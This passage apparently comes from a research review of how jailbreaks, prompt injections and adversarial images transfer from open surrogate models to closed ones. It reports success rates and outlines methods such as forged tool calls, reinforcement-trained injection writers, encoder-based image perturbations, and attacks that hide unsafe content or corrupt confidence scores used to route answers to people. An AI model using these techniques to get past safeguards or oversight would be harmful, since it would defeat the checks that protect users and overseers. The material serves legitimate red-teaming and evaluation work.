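Part of this asymmetry comes from how the transfer rate is calculated. If a tester tries the same attacks on two models, the number that succeed on both is the same in either direction, but the transfer rate divides it by the number that succeed on the source model. The rate is therefore always higher from the more robust model, on which fewer attacks succeed. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, the transfer rate was 20% from surrogate to target, but it would be 63% (60 of 95) from target to surrogate.

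In the competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5. If participants had tried the same attacks on both models, the transfer rate from Opus to Gemini would have been 17 times the rate from Gemini to Opus. They did not use a common set of attacks, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a difference in success rates is enough to produce a large asymmetry in transfer.

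Some apparent transfer also occurs because weak models comply easily. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks on three open models, two of which had at least 70 billion parameters, and tried them on six models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the small models gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks much more often than to harmless prompts. A small model can therefore provide early warning for a large one, which was the purpose of the study. But this comparison doesn't show that the jailbreaks transferred, because a tiny model with weak safeguards might have answered the plain harmful requests too.

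Neither point explains why the attacks from Opus 4.5 worked so well on such different models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to overcome strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for weaker models. *CounterSteer* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a general flaw. It replayed injections from an earlier challenge on two unrelated open models, gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B. Attacks that forged conversation turns or tool calls worked 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the type and model, and accounted for at least 90% of the successes on each undefended model. Attacks that used encoding or other disguises to evade detectors worked only about 0.4% of the time. Many of the same attacks worked on both models, far more than chance would produce.

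The competition results are similar. Forged tool calls, fake formatting and fake messages transferred most successfully, at a rate of around 30%. All of these attacks exploit the fact that models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

Selection offers a simpler explanation. An attack that beats a robust model is probably stronger than average and will probably work on most weaker models, whatever flaw it exploits. Differences in scenario difficulty may add to this effect. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios but broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 were easy on every model, the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 would transfer well even if their wording were not special. A fair test would compare attacks that broke robust models with attacks that broke weak ones in the same scenarios.

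An attack's strength depends partly on the target, so attacks from a more robust source model don't always work better. Among the four open models, gpt-oss-120B is the most robust, but its attacks worked on only 70% of tries on Qwen3 8B, compared with 82% for attacks from gpt-oss-20B and 92% for those from Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks from gpt-oss-120B also did worst on Llama.

Counting and selection would produce most of the pattern even if there were no general flaw. Forged roles are the best candidate for a flaw that many models share, but there is no direct evidence that attacks on robust models usually exploit such flaws.

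Even attacks that seem specific to one model can be useful predictors. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that authorise payments, ran every attack on all 14 of its models. At levels 2 to 4, only 83 of 2,809 attacks beat any model. Of these, 43 beat exactly one, and none beat more than five. On average, an attack that beat one model beat any given other model about 9% of the time. That rate is low, but it is about 25 times the success rate over all attacks and models, which was 0.36%. Part of this lift may arise because attacks that used several messages succeeded more often.

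### Attacks that work on stronger models

Attacks can also transfer from a weak surrogate to a much stronger target. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, trained a language model to write jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several messages. They trained it only against Llama 3.1 8B, and rewarded it for varying its strategies and wording as well as for success. They then replayed the attacks unchanged on closed models. The table shows success within ten tries for 520 AdvBench requests, with two other methods for comparison:

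| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 93.8% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| SEMA | 97.1% | 24.4% | 26.9% |
| CoFiBreak | 98.8% | 71.0% | 20.0% |

All three methods have almost the same success rate on the surrogate, Llama, but their rates on Opus 4.6 range from 1.9% to 71.0%, which a tester could not have predicted from the surrogate's results alone. These rates are over all requests, but transfer rates would be close to them because nearly every request succeeded on Llama. With one try instead of ten, CoFiBreak's rate on Opus 4.6 was only 27.9%.

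The ranking of the targets also depends on the attack. CoFiBreak was far more successful on Opus 4.6 than on GPT-5-mini, whereas the fake conversations of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues worked much better on GPT-5 than on either Claude model. The model versions differ, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But Song and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional settings, and Opus 4.6 to being led through instructions step by step. A developer's models may therefore look robust in one transfer study and vulnerable in another.

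Tests on models released since mid-2026 have mostly examined whether an attack method transfers, rather than whether fixed prompts do. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it whenever one succeeded. Training directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra failed because no attempt succeeded, so the attacker had no reward to learn from. They therefore trained it against GPT-5-nano first, then Luna, then Terra. The final attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of test cases on Terra.

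Without further training, the same attacker also worked on six models it had never seen. Its success rate within ten attempts was 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna, 35.5% on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, 21.8% on Gemini-3.6-flash and 95.4% on the open DeepSeek-v4-flash. A standard fixed injection never worked on these four. Because the attacker writes new injections for each task, these figures measure how well skill in attacking one model carries over to others, not how often the same text would work on two models.

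*For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a study that uses published jailbreak research to build attacks, reports a similar contrast on GPT-5.6 Sol. Four existing attacks all scored 0% on 50 AdvBench requests, so an auditor who tried only those would have seen no successful attacks on these requests. One version of the study's own method scored 38% according to one judge and 36% according to another. A second version scored 8% and 50% with the same judges, so the exact rates are uncertain.

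### Testing a robust target with a weaker surrogate

An open surrogate is often less robust than the closed model it stands in for, so the auditor has to rely on attacks transferring from a less robust model to a more robust one, which is the harder direction. In the competition, Qwen3 VL would have been a very misleading surrogate for Opus 4.5. An auditor who replayed its 276 sampled attacks on Opus 4.5 would have found at most one that worked, even though participants had broken Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios.

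Attacks that work on the target can also work on a weaker surrogate. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, so many of them would have counted as successes on a weaker model. The difficulty is finding them, because most searches stop at the first success, which comes early on a weak surrogate. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues reached a score of at least 4 on every request within ten attempts on Qwen3 8B. On gpt-oss-120B, ten attempts were enough for only 40% of requests, and 100 attempts for 90%. The longer search produces attacks that have had to overcome stronger safeguards.

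Training an attacker on a weak model has the same problem. When Yin and colleagues first trained their attacker against GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, it learned to beat GPT-4o-mini but then made almost no progress against GPT-5.6-Luna. Its final success rate within ten attempts was 1.4%, compared with 87.5% for the attacker that started with GPT-5-nano.

Results from Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues suggest choosing surrogates for their robustness rather than their size, although the researchers recommend larger open models. Attacks found on gpt-oss-20B worked on gpt-oss-120B four times as often as attacks found on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, but this may be partly because the two gpt-oss models belong to the same family.

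A tester can also make an open surrogate more robust before attacking it. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained an attacker against gpt-oss-20B defended with SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions. A fixed set of 100 injections from this attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 90% on GPT-4o-mini and 75% on gpt-oss-120B. Success on other targets varied widely. According to the study, a low rate doesn't show that a target would resist attacks adapted to it.

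## How often do image attacks carry over to closed models?

An attacker may alter an image either to jailbreak a model or to make it misdescribe the image, so that it reports a man asleep among cats where a person sees a butterfly. Discussions of "image attacks" often mix the two, although they transfer very differently. In 2026 studies, the best misdescription attacks succeeded more than half the time on nearly every closed model tested. Image jailbreaks built on open models have mostly failed to transfer.

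### How to make a model see a different picture

A model that accepts images usually passes each one through an image encoder, which turns it into a representation the language model can use. The encoders inside closed models are secret, but several others are public. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a photograph and its caption similar representations.

The attacker starts with a source image *x* and picks another image *y*, the goal image, whose content she wants the model to report. She then looks for a small change *δ* that makes public encoders represent *x* + *δ* much as they represent *y*. With *M* encoders *f*₁ to *f*_*M*, she tries to maximise the average similarity

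(1/*M*) × Σ cos(*f*ₘ(*x* + *δ*), *f*ₘ(*y*)),

while changing no colour value by more than a fixed limit, usually 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Most methods also crop or vary the image during the search, so that the change doesn't depend on one exact view. The search takes a few minutes per image on a single graphics card and sends no queries to the closed model.

To test an attack, researchers ask the closed model to describe both the altered image and the goal image. A language model then scores how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1, and the attack usually counts as successful if the score is above 0.5.

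The surrogates here are only encoders and don't write descriptions, so an attack can't succeed or fail on them in the way it does on the target. The studies therefore report the attack success rate over all image pairs, not a transfer rate, and they don't estimate missed attacks.

### A stronger attack with the same surrogates

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared a new method, O-Attack, with six others, including M-Attack from 2025, on 1,000 image pairs. M-Attack and O-Attack used the same three CLIP encoders and the same limit of 16. The table shows their success rates on five of the ten commercial models tested, along with those of M-Attack-V2, a successor to M-Attack that used a fourth CLIP encoder.

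| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 46.3% | 70.6% |
| Average of all ten | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

M-Attack was weak, so an auditor who had tried only that attack on GPT-5.4 might have wrongly concluded that the model resisted most image attacks. AnyAttack and COA, the two oldest kinds of method in the comparison, would have been even more misleading, since they succeeded on only 2.3% and 1.8% of pairs.

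A weak attack can also rank targets incorrectly by robustness. Step 3.7 Flash looked considerably more robust than MiMo V2.5 under M-Attack, but O-Attack succeeded more often on Step 3.7 Flash than on MiMo V2.5.

M-Attack compares only the final outputs of each encoder, which Nie and colleagues think ties the attack too closely to the surrogates. They measured similarity between encoders with centred kernel alignment (CKA) and found that some earlier layers of the largest CLIP encoder were more similar than its final layer to the encoder of InternVL3.5, an open target. Their attack, O-Attack, therefore uses many of the late layers. It also compares the image with written captions, randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the search, and favours changes that work about equally well on every encoder. Nie and colleagues note, as Gupta and colleagues do, that a high CKA doesn't guarantee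 transfer.

Even small choices in the search can have large effects on how often attacks carry over. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested a method called FRA-Attack on 100 image pairs and three closed models, and it succeeded 60.0% of the time on average. With the same surrogates and targets, the rate fell to 29.0% when they stopped the search after 50 steps instead of 300, and to 38.0% when each step no longer carried over some of the direction of earlier steps.

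The success rate also depends on how much the attack is allowed to change the image. With a limit of 8 instead of 16, O-Attack's average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%, and M-Attack's fell from 39.7% to 12.2%. Damage to the image can't explain these successes, because damage alone wouldn't make a model describe a specific different picture.

However, the changes may faintly depict the goal image. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's changes, they could see outlines of objects from that image. Gemini 3.1 described one altered image as a composite with a duck superimposed on it, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 called another distorted. Part of the transfer may therefore come from features that any good encoder should detect, as with attacks built on adversarially trained classifiers, rather than from a flaw that CLIP shares with the target.

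### Newer closed models

The most recent results, from October 2026, are in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* by Jia, Qin and colleagues. The paper tests a method called IAU-FOA on five models that were recent in August. IAU-FOA matches the two images both as a whole and in small regions, and varies brightness and colour during the search. The table compares it with MPCAttack, an earlier 2026 method. Both methods used the same five surrogate encoders and 1,000 image pairs.

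| Target | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

With either method, the GPT-5.6 models are harder to attack than the other two. But the gap between GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5 is 43 percentage points with MPCAttack and 20 with IAU-FOA, so much of the apparent difference in robustness comes from the choice of attack.

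Image attacks show little sign of the steep decline seen with text suffixes. IAU-FOA succeeded on 67.2% of pairs on GPT-5.4 and 69.6% on GPT-5.5, slightly more than on the GPT-5.6 models. Its success rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. These models differ in size and purpose as well as age, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of newer training.

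Weaker attacks can make newer models' gains in robustness look larger than they are. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that M-Attack's success rate was 68.1% on the older GPT-4o and 23.0% on GPT-5.4, a fall of two-thirds. The success rate of the paper's own method, PRAF-Attack, fell by only a third, from 92.5% to 60.8%.

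### Where to set the success threshold

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 is 29.1% in the O-Attack study, but Wang and colleagues also report a figure of 2.1%. They do not contradict each other, because the first counts similarity scores above 0.5 and the second uses a threshold of 0.8. At 0.5, Wang and colleagues got 23.0%. They scored the same descriptions at five thresholds:

| Threshold | M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 |
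|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.0% | 60.8% |
| 0.6 | 9.8% | 40.8% |
| 0.7 | 6.5% | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Under the judge's instructions, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the two descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or are missing details, while 0.8 or more means they have the same subject and are closely related. The right threshold depends on the harm. A threshold of 0.5 may be strict enough for an attacker who wants a stop sign reported as a different sign, because only the main subject needs to change, but an attacker who needs a particular scene reported in detail might require 0.8. Yuan and colleagues measured a 55.4% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-5.4 with a threshold of 0.3, which also admits descriptions that share only a general theme.

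The threshold also affects comparisons between attacks and between targets. PRAF-Attack succeeded 2.6 times as often as M-Attack at a threshold of 0.5 and more than eight times as often at 0.8. At 0.5, PRAF-Attack succeeded more often on Gemini 2.5 (81.3%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%). At 0.9, the rates were 7.3% on Gemini and 9.0% on Claude, a difference that could be due to chance.

Studies with nearly the same threshold still get different results. Four tested M-Attack on GPT-5.4 with about 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5, and got 21.9%, 23.0%, 23.4% and 29.1%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the highest figure and the others. The studies drew their goal images separately and worded their requests for descriptions differently. One used the plain request "Describe this image", and two others limited the answer to 20 or 25 words. The lowest figure came from Jia and colleagues,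 although they gave M-Attack five surrogates instead of three and also accepted scores of exactly 0.5, both of which should have raised the figure.

For this reason, O-Attack's 77.2% on GPT-5.4 doesn't show that it is stronger than IAU-FOA, which scored 67.2% in a different study. M-Attack-V2 also scored higher in the O-Attack study (46.5%) than in the IAU-FOA study (38.3%). Comparing O-Attack and IAU-FOA fairly would require testing both on the same images with the same judge.

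A success rate should also be compared with the rate at which images would count as successes even if the attack had no effect. This background rate is close to zero on most targets, because the description of an unrelated photograph rarely resembles that of the goal image. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, four weak older attacks succeeded on at most 2% of pairs on every target except the open model Gemma 3 27B, where they succeeded on 9% to 16%. M-Attack's 18.9% on Gemma may therefore mostly reflect how Gemma describes images or how the judge scores them. Using a stricter threshold of 0.9 didn't remove the problem, since the weak attacks still scored 4% to 10% and M-Attack scored 7.7%. Testing the unaltered source images would measure the background rate directly. Having a model describe the same goal image twice would show how high a perfect attack could score, since the two descriptions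 would not always match.

Measuring similarity to a goal image can also understate an attack's damage. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about altered images. M-Attack cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 69.6% to 35.9%, although it imposed the goal image's content on only 29.1% of pairs. An attack that counts as a failure may therefore often still prevent the model from correctly answering questions about the original picture. It isn't clear how much of the drop in accuracy random changes of the same size would have caused.

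### How many surrogates, and of what kind

Liu and colleagues built attacks using several surrogate networks. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) extended this work to larger sets of surrogates and found that success kept rising as the number of surrogates grew.

Attack success rises most with the first few surrogates. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded on 2.0% of pairs against GPT-5.4 with a single small CLIP encoder and on 23.4% with three encoders. The same change raised FRA-Attack's success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 from 23% to 76.8%. A tester with one surrogate would have judged both targets far more robust than they are.

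A better method partly makes up for having fewer surrogates. With one surrogate encoder, O-Attack had an average success rate of 60.0% on six commercial models, compared with 46.2% for FOA-Attack, an older method, with three. O-Attack's average rose to 70.3% or 74.9% with two encoders, depending on the pair, and to 81.4% with three. A fourth raised it only to 82.2%, perhaps because that encoder had the same design as one of the first three and differed mainly in its training data.

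Adding different kinds of encoders as surrogates can raise success rates further. Wang and colleagues added two surrogates to M-Attack's three CLIP encoders: DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and the encoder of InternVL3-1B, a small open model that accepts images and text. The average success rate on six open targets rose from 56.3% to 68.1%. The largest gain was on InternVL3-78B, a much bigger model from the same series as InternVL3-1B, where the rate rose from 43.1% to 66.1%. On the other five targets, it rose by 7.5 to 11.4 points. Two other attacks also gained most on InternVL3-78B, which suggests that a related surrogate helps. However, M-Attack gained the least on InternVL3.5-14B, from the next generation of the series, so using a surrogate from the same family doesn't reliably lead to a larger gain.

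A difference in encoder type can reduce the transfer of attacks built only on CLIP without protecting the target from a stronger attack. Yuan and colleagues tested open targets with several types of encoder. FRA-Attack succeeded on 57% to 87% of pairs on five of these targets but only 28.0% on Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3's encoder, SigLIP, doesn't seem to fully explain the drop, because the same attack succeeded on about 80% of pairs on Qwen3-VL, which uses a later version of SigLIP. O-Attack, using only CLIP surrogates, also reached 71.4% on a smaller Gemma 3 model.

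Nobody outside the company knows which type of encoder a closed model uses, so a tester can't choose a surrogate to match it. She would do better to use several surrogates with different encoder types than several with the same type.

### Image processing and reasoning

A product may resize, compress or smooth an image before its model receives it. Jia and colleagues tested six methods of removing adversarial changes, using 100 image pairs and six commercial models. The IAU-FOA attack had an average success rate of 85.5% without any of these methods, 80.3% after ordinary JPEG compression and 58.7% after the most effective method, a program trained to clean images.

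Blurring the images slightly has a much larger effect. After Yuan and colleagues did this, FRA-Attack succeeded on 3% of 100 pairs on GPT-5.4, 29% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 22% on Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate test on 100 pairs without blurring, the rates were 43%, 82% and 55%. Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest didn't protect the models, and the rate on GPT-5.4 was higher, at 59%. The attack's search already included random crops, which may be why cropping didn't weaken it. An attacker who expected blurring could add it to the search too.

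Letting the target reason before answering made little difference to attack success rates. FRA-Attack's rate changed by less than three points on each of three closed models when reasoning was turned on. O-Attack's rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning. This makes sense if the attack changes what reaches the language model, since reasoning can't recover visual information that the encoder has lost. That would also help explain why an encoder alone can serve as a surrogate for a much larger model.

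### Images that unlock forbidden help

Making a model misdescribe an image can be enough to defeat a safeguard. Nie and colleagues asked two closed models whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. After O-Attack altered the unsafe images, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models described some violent pictures as ordinary scenes, such as people walking near a wall. The attack only changed what the models reported seeing, and didn't make them willing to help with requests they would otherwise refuse.

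Attempts to jailbreak models with transferred images have gone much worse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models that accept images and text. They optimised single images to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were optimised on, even when several models were attacked at once, but they hardly ever worked on any other model, including those with the same image encoder or language model.

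Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between models that started out identical and were then trained on slightly different data, and between different training stages of one model. They could also improve transfer to a particular target by attacking a larger group of models very similar to it. An outside tester rarely has even one model that similar to a closed model.

*UltraBreak* (February 2026) describes image jailbreaks designed to transfer better, but the images had almost no effect on GPT-5. The model gave harmful help in 26% of cases with the images and 24% with no attack, so nearly all of the successes could have come from requests it would have answered anyway. Other attacks, such as PHANTOM, combine an image with text, so a tester has to try the text alone before attributing any success to the image.

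Gupta and colleagues attribute failures like these to differences between the models' projectors. If this were the only cause, we would expect misdescription attacks to fail too, because their altered images pass through the same projectors.

Misdescription attacks probably carry over more often than jailbreaks because they move the image's encoding towards that of a real photograph. Every developer trains the whole model to interpret real photographs correctly, so models with different encoders and projectors should give similar descriptions. No ordinary photograph means "comply with any request", so a jailbreak image has to rely on an unusual encoding whose effect depends on the details of one model. Safety training also makes jailbreaks harder, but it doesn't discourage models from describing ordinary scenes. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has yet separated the effects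 of encoding and safety training.

The failures are weak evidence that closed models are safe from image jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues succeeded against the open models whose weights they could use, so someone with a closed model's weights might well find images that jailbreak it. A tester limited to surrogates would probably miss those images.

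## When does a surrogate overstate or understate the risk?

An open model can overstate a closed model's vulnerability to one attack and understate its vulnerability to another. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) released 47,524 jailbreaks that combine text with an image. They created the jailbreaks on six open models using five families of attack, then tried 1,100 from each family on nine open and six closed models. BAP rewords the request and slightly alters the image to make the model more agreeable. IDEATOR has another model write the text and the image prompts over several turns. The other three families put the harmful text inside the image. MML disguises the text and asks the model to decode it, FC Attack draws it as a flowchart, and CSDJ splits it up and mixes the parts with unrelated pictures.

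The table shows success rates on two open models that could serve as surrogates and three closed ones:

| Family | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 22.0% | 39.8% | 49.1% | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| IDEATOR | 27.4% | 18.8% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 26.1% |
| MML | 96.1% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 2.8% | 14.6% |
| FC Attack | 18.9% | 77.3% | 71.4% | 63.5% | 67.5% |
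| CSDJ | 51.4% | 69.4% | 83.2% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Average | 43.1% | 58.3% | 65.2% | 43.5% | 45.1% |

MML almost always works on Gemma and almost never on Opus 4.7. FC Attack seldom works on Gemma but succeeds about two-thirds of the time on both Claude models. These differences cancel out in the average success rates, which are 43.1% for Gemma and 43.5% for Opus 4.7. An auditor who compared only the averages would think Gemma an excellent surrogate and would worry about the wrong attacks.

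Gallivanone and colleagues say they used the same attacks on every model, but this can't be quite true of MML. One category has 80 attacks in the set, so its success rates should be multiples of 1.25%, but Gemma's is 95.56%, so some of the MML attacks probably differed between models. Their automated judge may also make different mistakes on different models. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap of more than 90 percentage points.

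### Ranking the five families

A surrogate with the wrong success rates could still put the attacks in the right order of danger. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. If *d* is the difference between a family's rank on the surrogate and its rank on the target, then for five families

*r* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / 120,

which is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

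On Qwen3.6-27B, the attacks rank from most to least successful as MML, FC Attack, CSDJ, BAP, IDEATOR. The order on GPT-5.5 is the same except that FC Attack and CSDJ swap places, so the squared rank differences (*d*²) sum to 2 and the rank correlation *r* is 0.9. On Opus 4.8, the order is CSDJ, FC Attack, BAP, IDEATOR, MML. Compared with Qwen, MML moves four places, CSDJ two, and BAP and IDEATOR one each, so the sum is 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22 and *r* is −0.1. For Gemma and Opus 4.8, the sum is 28 and *r* is −0.4.

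Qwen's results predict the order well on GPT-5.5 but not at all on Opus 4.8. A tester who had only those results could not tell whether they predicted the order on her own target.

Five families can only illustrate the point. Without MML, the correlation between Qwen and Opus 4.8 would rise from −0.1 to 0.8, so a single family accounts for most of the disagreement. The high correlation with GPT-5.5 is not very strong evidence either, since a random order would give 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. Qwen3.6 was also one of the six models on which the researchers made the attacks, and about a fifth of the collection comes from it. Some of the attacks may therefore work better on Qwen than on a model that wasn't used to make them, such as Gemma.

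### Weaker surrogates

Attacks found on a weak model often fail on a more robust one, so a weak surrogate usually overstates the success rate. Ministral-3-14B was the most vulnerable of the nine open models in PHANTOM, with an average attack success rate of 75.5%. BAP succeeded in 67.7% of attempts on Ministral-3-14B but 7.9% on Claude Opus 4.6. For IDEATOR, the rates were 72.7% and 8.8%.

Attack success on a surrogate as weak as Ministral is not an upper limit on the target's vulnerability. FC Attack succeeded more often on Opus 4.6 (70.8%) than on Ministral (61.3%), and CSDJ succeeded about equally often on both.

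A very vulnerable surrogate also can't show where the target is weakest. MML succeeded on at least 90% of attempts on Gemma in all ten harm categories, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro its success rate was 0.9% in the privacy category and 93.7% in the one that includes medical and financial advice.

### Safeguards outside the model

An attack on a product with filters succeeds only if the request gets past the input filter, the model complies, and the answer gets past the output filter. The success rate on the whole system therefore can't exceed either the success rate on the bare model or the share of attempts that pass the filters.

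*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten jailbreak methods with six filters. On Mistral 7B, a small open model, the TAP method succeeded on 98% of requests. Only 8% of its attempts got past LlamaGuard, an open filter from Meta, at both the input and the output, so at most 8% could have succeeded against the model and filter together. The choice of filter made a large difference. CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task, succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI's moderation tool let through 41% of CodeChameleon's attempts, and LlamaGuard 13%.

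Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every method they tested can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated the practical danger. But any given product has only certain filters, and its developer has to keep them from blocking too many ordinary requests. PromptGuard caught almost every attack in the study, but it also flagged nearly all of 417 harmless prompts on similar topics. LlamaGuard flagged 6% of those prompts, and OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter, flagged 14%.

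Filters catch some attacks more often than others, so a tester can't correct for filtering by multiplying every success rate by the same factor. LlamaGuard flagged 87% of the TAP prompts written against Mistral, but only 71% of those written against Llama 3.1 8B, which was harder to jailbreak. Most of the attack methods weren't designed to evade filters. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for prompts that avoid it, so these tests may overstate the protection filters give.

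Blocked responses create a related problem. The closed models in PHANTOM sometimes returned an empty reply, most likely because of a content filter, and Gallivanone and colleagues counted these as failed attacks. The Claude models did this much more often than the GPT and Gemini models. Counting empty replies as failures makes sense when testing whether an attacker can get help through that interface. But an empty reply doesn't show that the model would have refused, and the same attack might succeed through an interface without the filter. The open models ran on the researchers' own hardware, so part of the difference between Gemma and the Claude models may come from filters that Gemma didn't have.

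### The Gmail malware detector

Even an exact copy of part of the target can give a wrong estimate of how vulnerable the whole target is. Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the types of attached files, so that it can send PDFs, for example, to a scanner for malicious PDFs. Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used the public version to find small changes that would make Magika misidentify a file without stopping the file from working. In a test of seven common file types, changing 13 bytes was enough to cause a misidentification for 90% of files.

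That figure overstates the risk to Gmail, because an attacker has to do more than fool Magika. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to their own account. They had to choose a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't already recognise, evade older tools for identifying file types, and remove the file's extension, because Gmail seemed to send anything labelled as a PDF straight to the PDF scanner. The message arrived, which proved that the whole system could fail, but one delivery doesn't show how often it would.

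Google then fixed the weakness. The new production model uses one round of a standard encryption method, with a secret key, to scramble each file before classifying it. An attacker with the resources to train hundreds of surrogates would now need to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Anyone who tests the old public version will therefore find a flaw that Gmail no longer has.

The same study also shows how a surrogate can understate the risk. Nasr and colleagues considered what would have happened if Google had published a retrained copy of Magika and kept the production weights secret. They trained a surrogate that differed from the target only in its random starting point and the order of its training data. Attacks that changed 10 bytes fooled the target 35% of the time when built on this single surrogate, compared with 90% for white-box attacks built on the target's own weights.

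Building the attacks on many surrogates at once recovered most of the difference. When the target also read slightly different parts of each file, the researchers could still exceed 90%, but they trained up to 4,096 surrogates to do it. So a low transfer rate may mean only that the tester had too few surrogates.

Fixes can also make jailbreak results out of date. MML's success rate fell from 56.2% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.8% on Opus 4.7, while no other attack family in PHANTOM fell by more than eight percentage points. This suggests a change to the model or its filters that affects MML in particular. An auditor who relied on the Opus 4.6 result would overstate Opus 4.7's vulnerability to MML. The rate rose to 14.6% on Opus 4.8, so the protection seems to have weakened somewhat.

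### Attackers who adapt

A fix that stops a known attack may not stop a modified version of it, so tests that use a fixed set of attacks tend to understate the risk from anyone who can study the target's defences. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve jailbreaks. Some systems measure how confident a model is in its answer and pass doubtful answers to a person. The researchers altered images so that the model gave the same answers but appeared confident when wrong and doubtful when right.

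They measured the damage with the AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one. A value near zero means that the scores are almost completely misleading. One possible defence is randomised smoothing, which averages the confidence score over several noisy copies of the image. The table shows the AUROC with this defence for two models and two sets of questions:

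| Model and questions | No attack | Attack built without smoothing | Attack built against smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, GQA | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, POPE | 0.671 | 0.637 | 0.123 |
| InternVL3.5-2B, GQA | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.175 |

The transfer test in the middle column, which uses the target without its defence as the surrogate, makes smoothing look more effective than it is, at least on the two models where the researchers also tried the adaptive attack (last column). A tester who ran only the transfer test would conclude that smoothing had almost solved the problem.

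This adaptive attacker had white-box access, which someone attacking a closed model wouldn't have. In another experiment, Khanmohammadi and colleagues had a separate model check the answers and gave the attacker increasing access to this checker. The average AUROC fell from 0.655 without an attack to 0.571 under attacks transferred from the answering model. It was 0.601 when the attacker could see only whether the checker accepted an answer, 0.480 when the attacker could also see its numerical score, and 0.287 when the attacker could compute its gradients. The transfer test therefore understated the damage from an attacker who could see scores or gradients, but not from one who could see only decisions.

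Testing one confidence score only with attacks built on a surrogate would have hidden its vulnerability almost entirely. The attacks reduced the score's AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76 on the model they were built for, but the same images reduced it by at most 0.05 on any other model.

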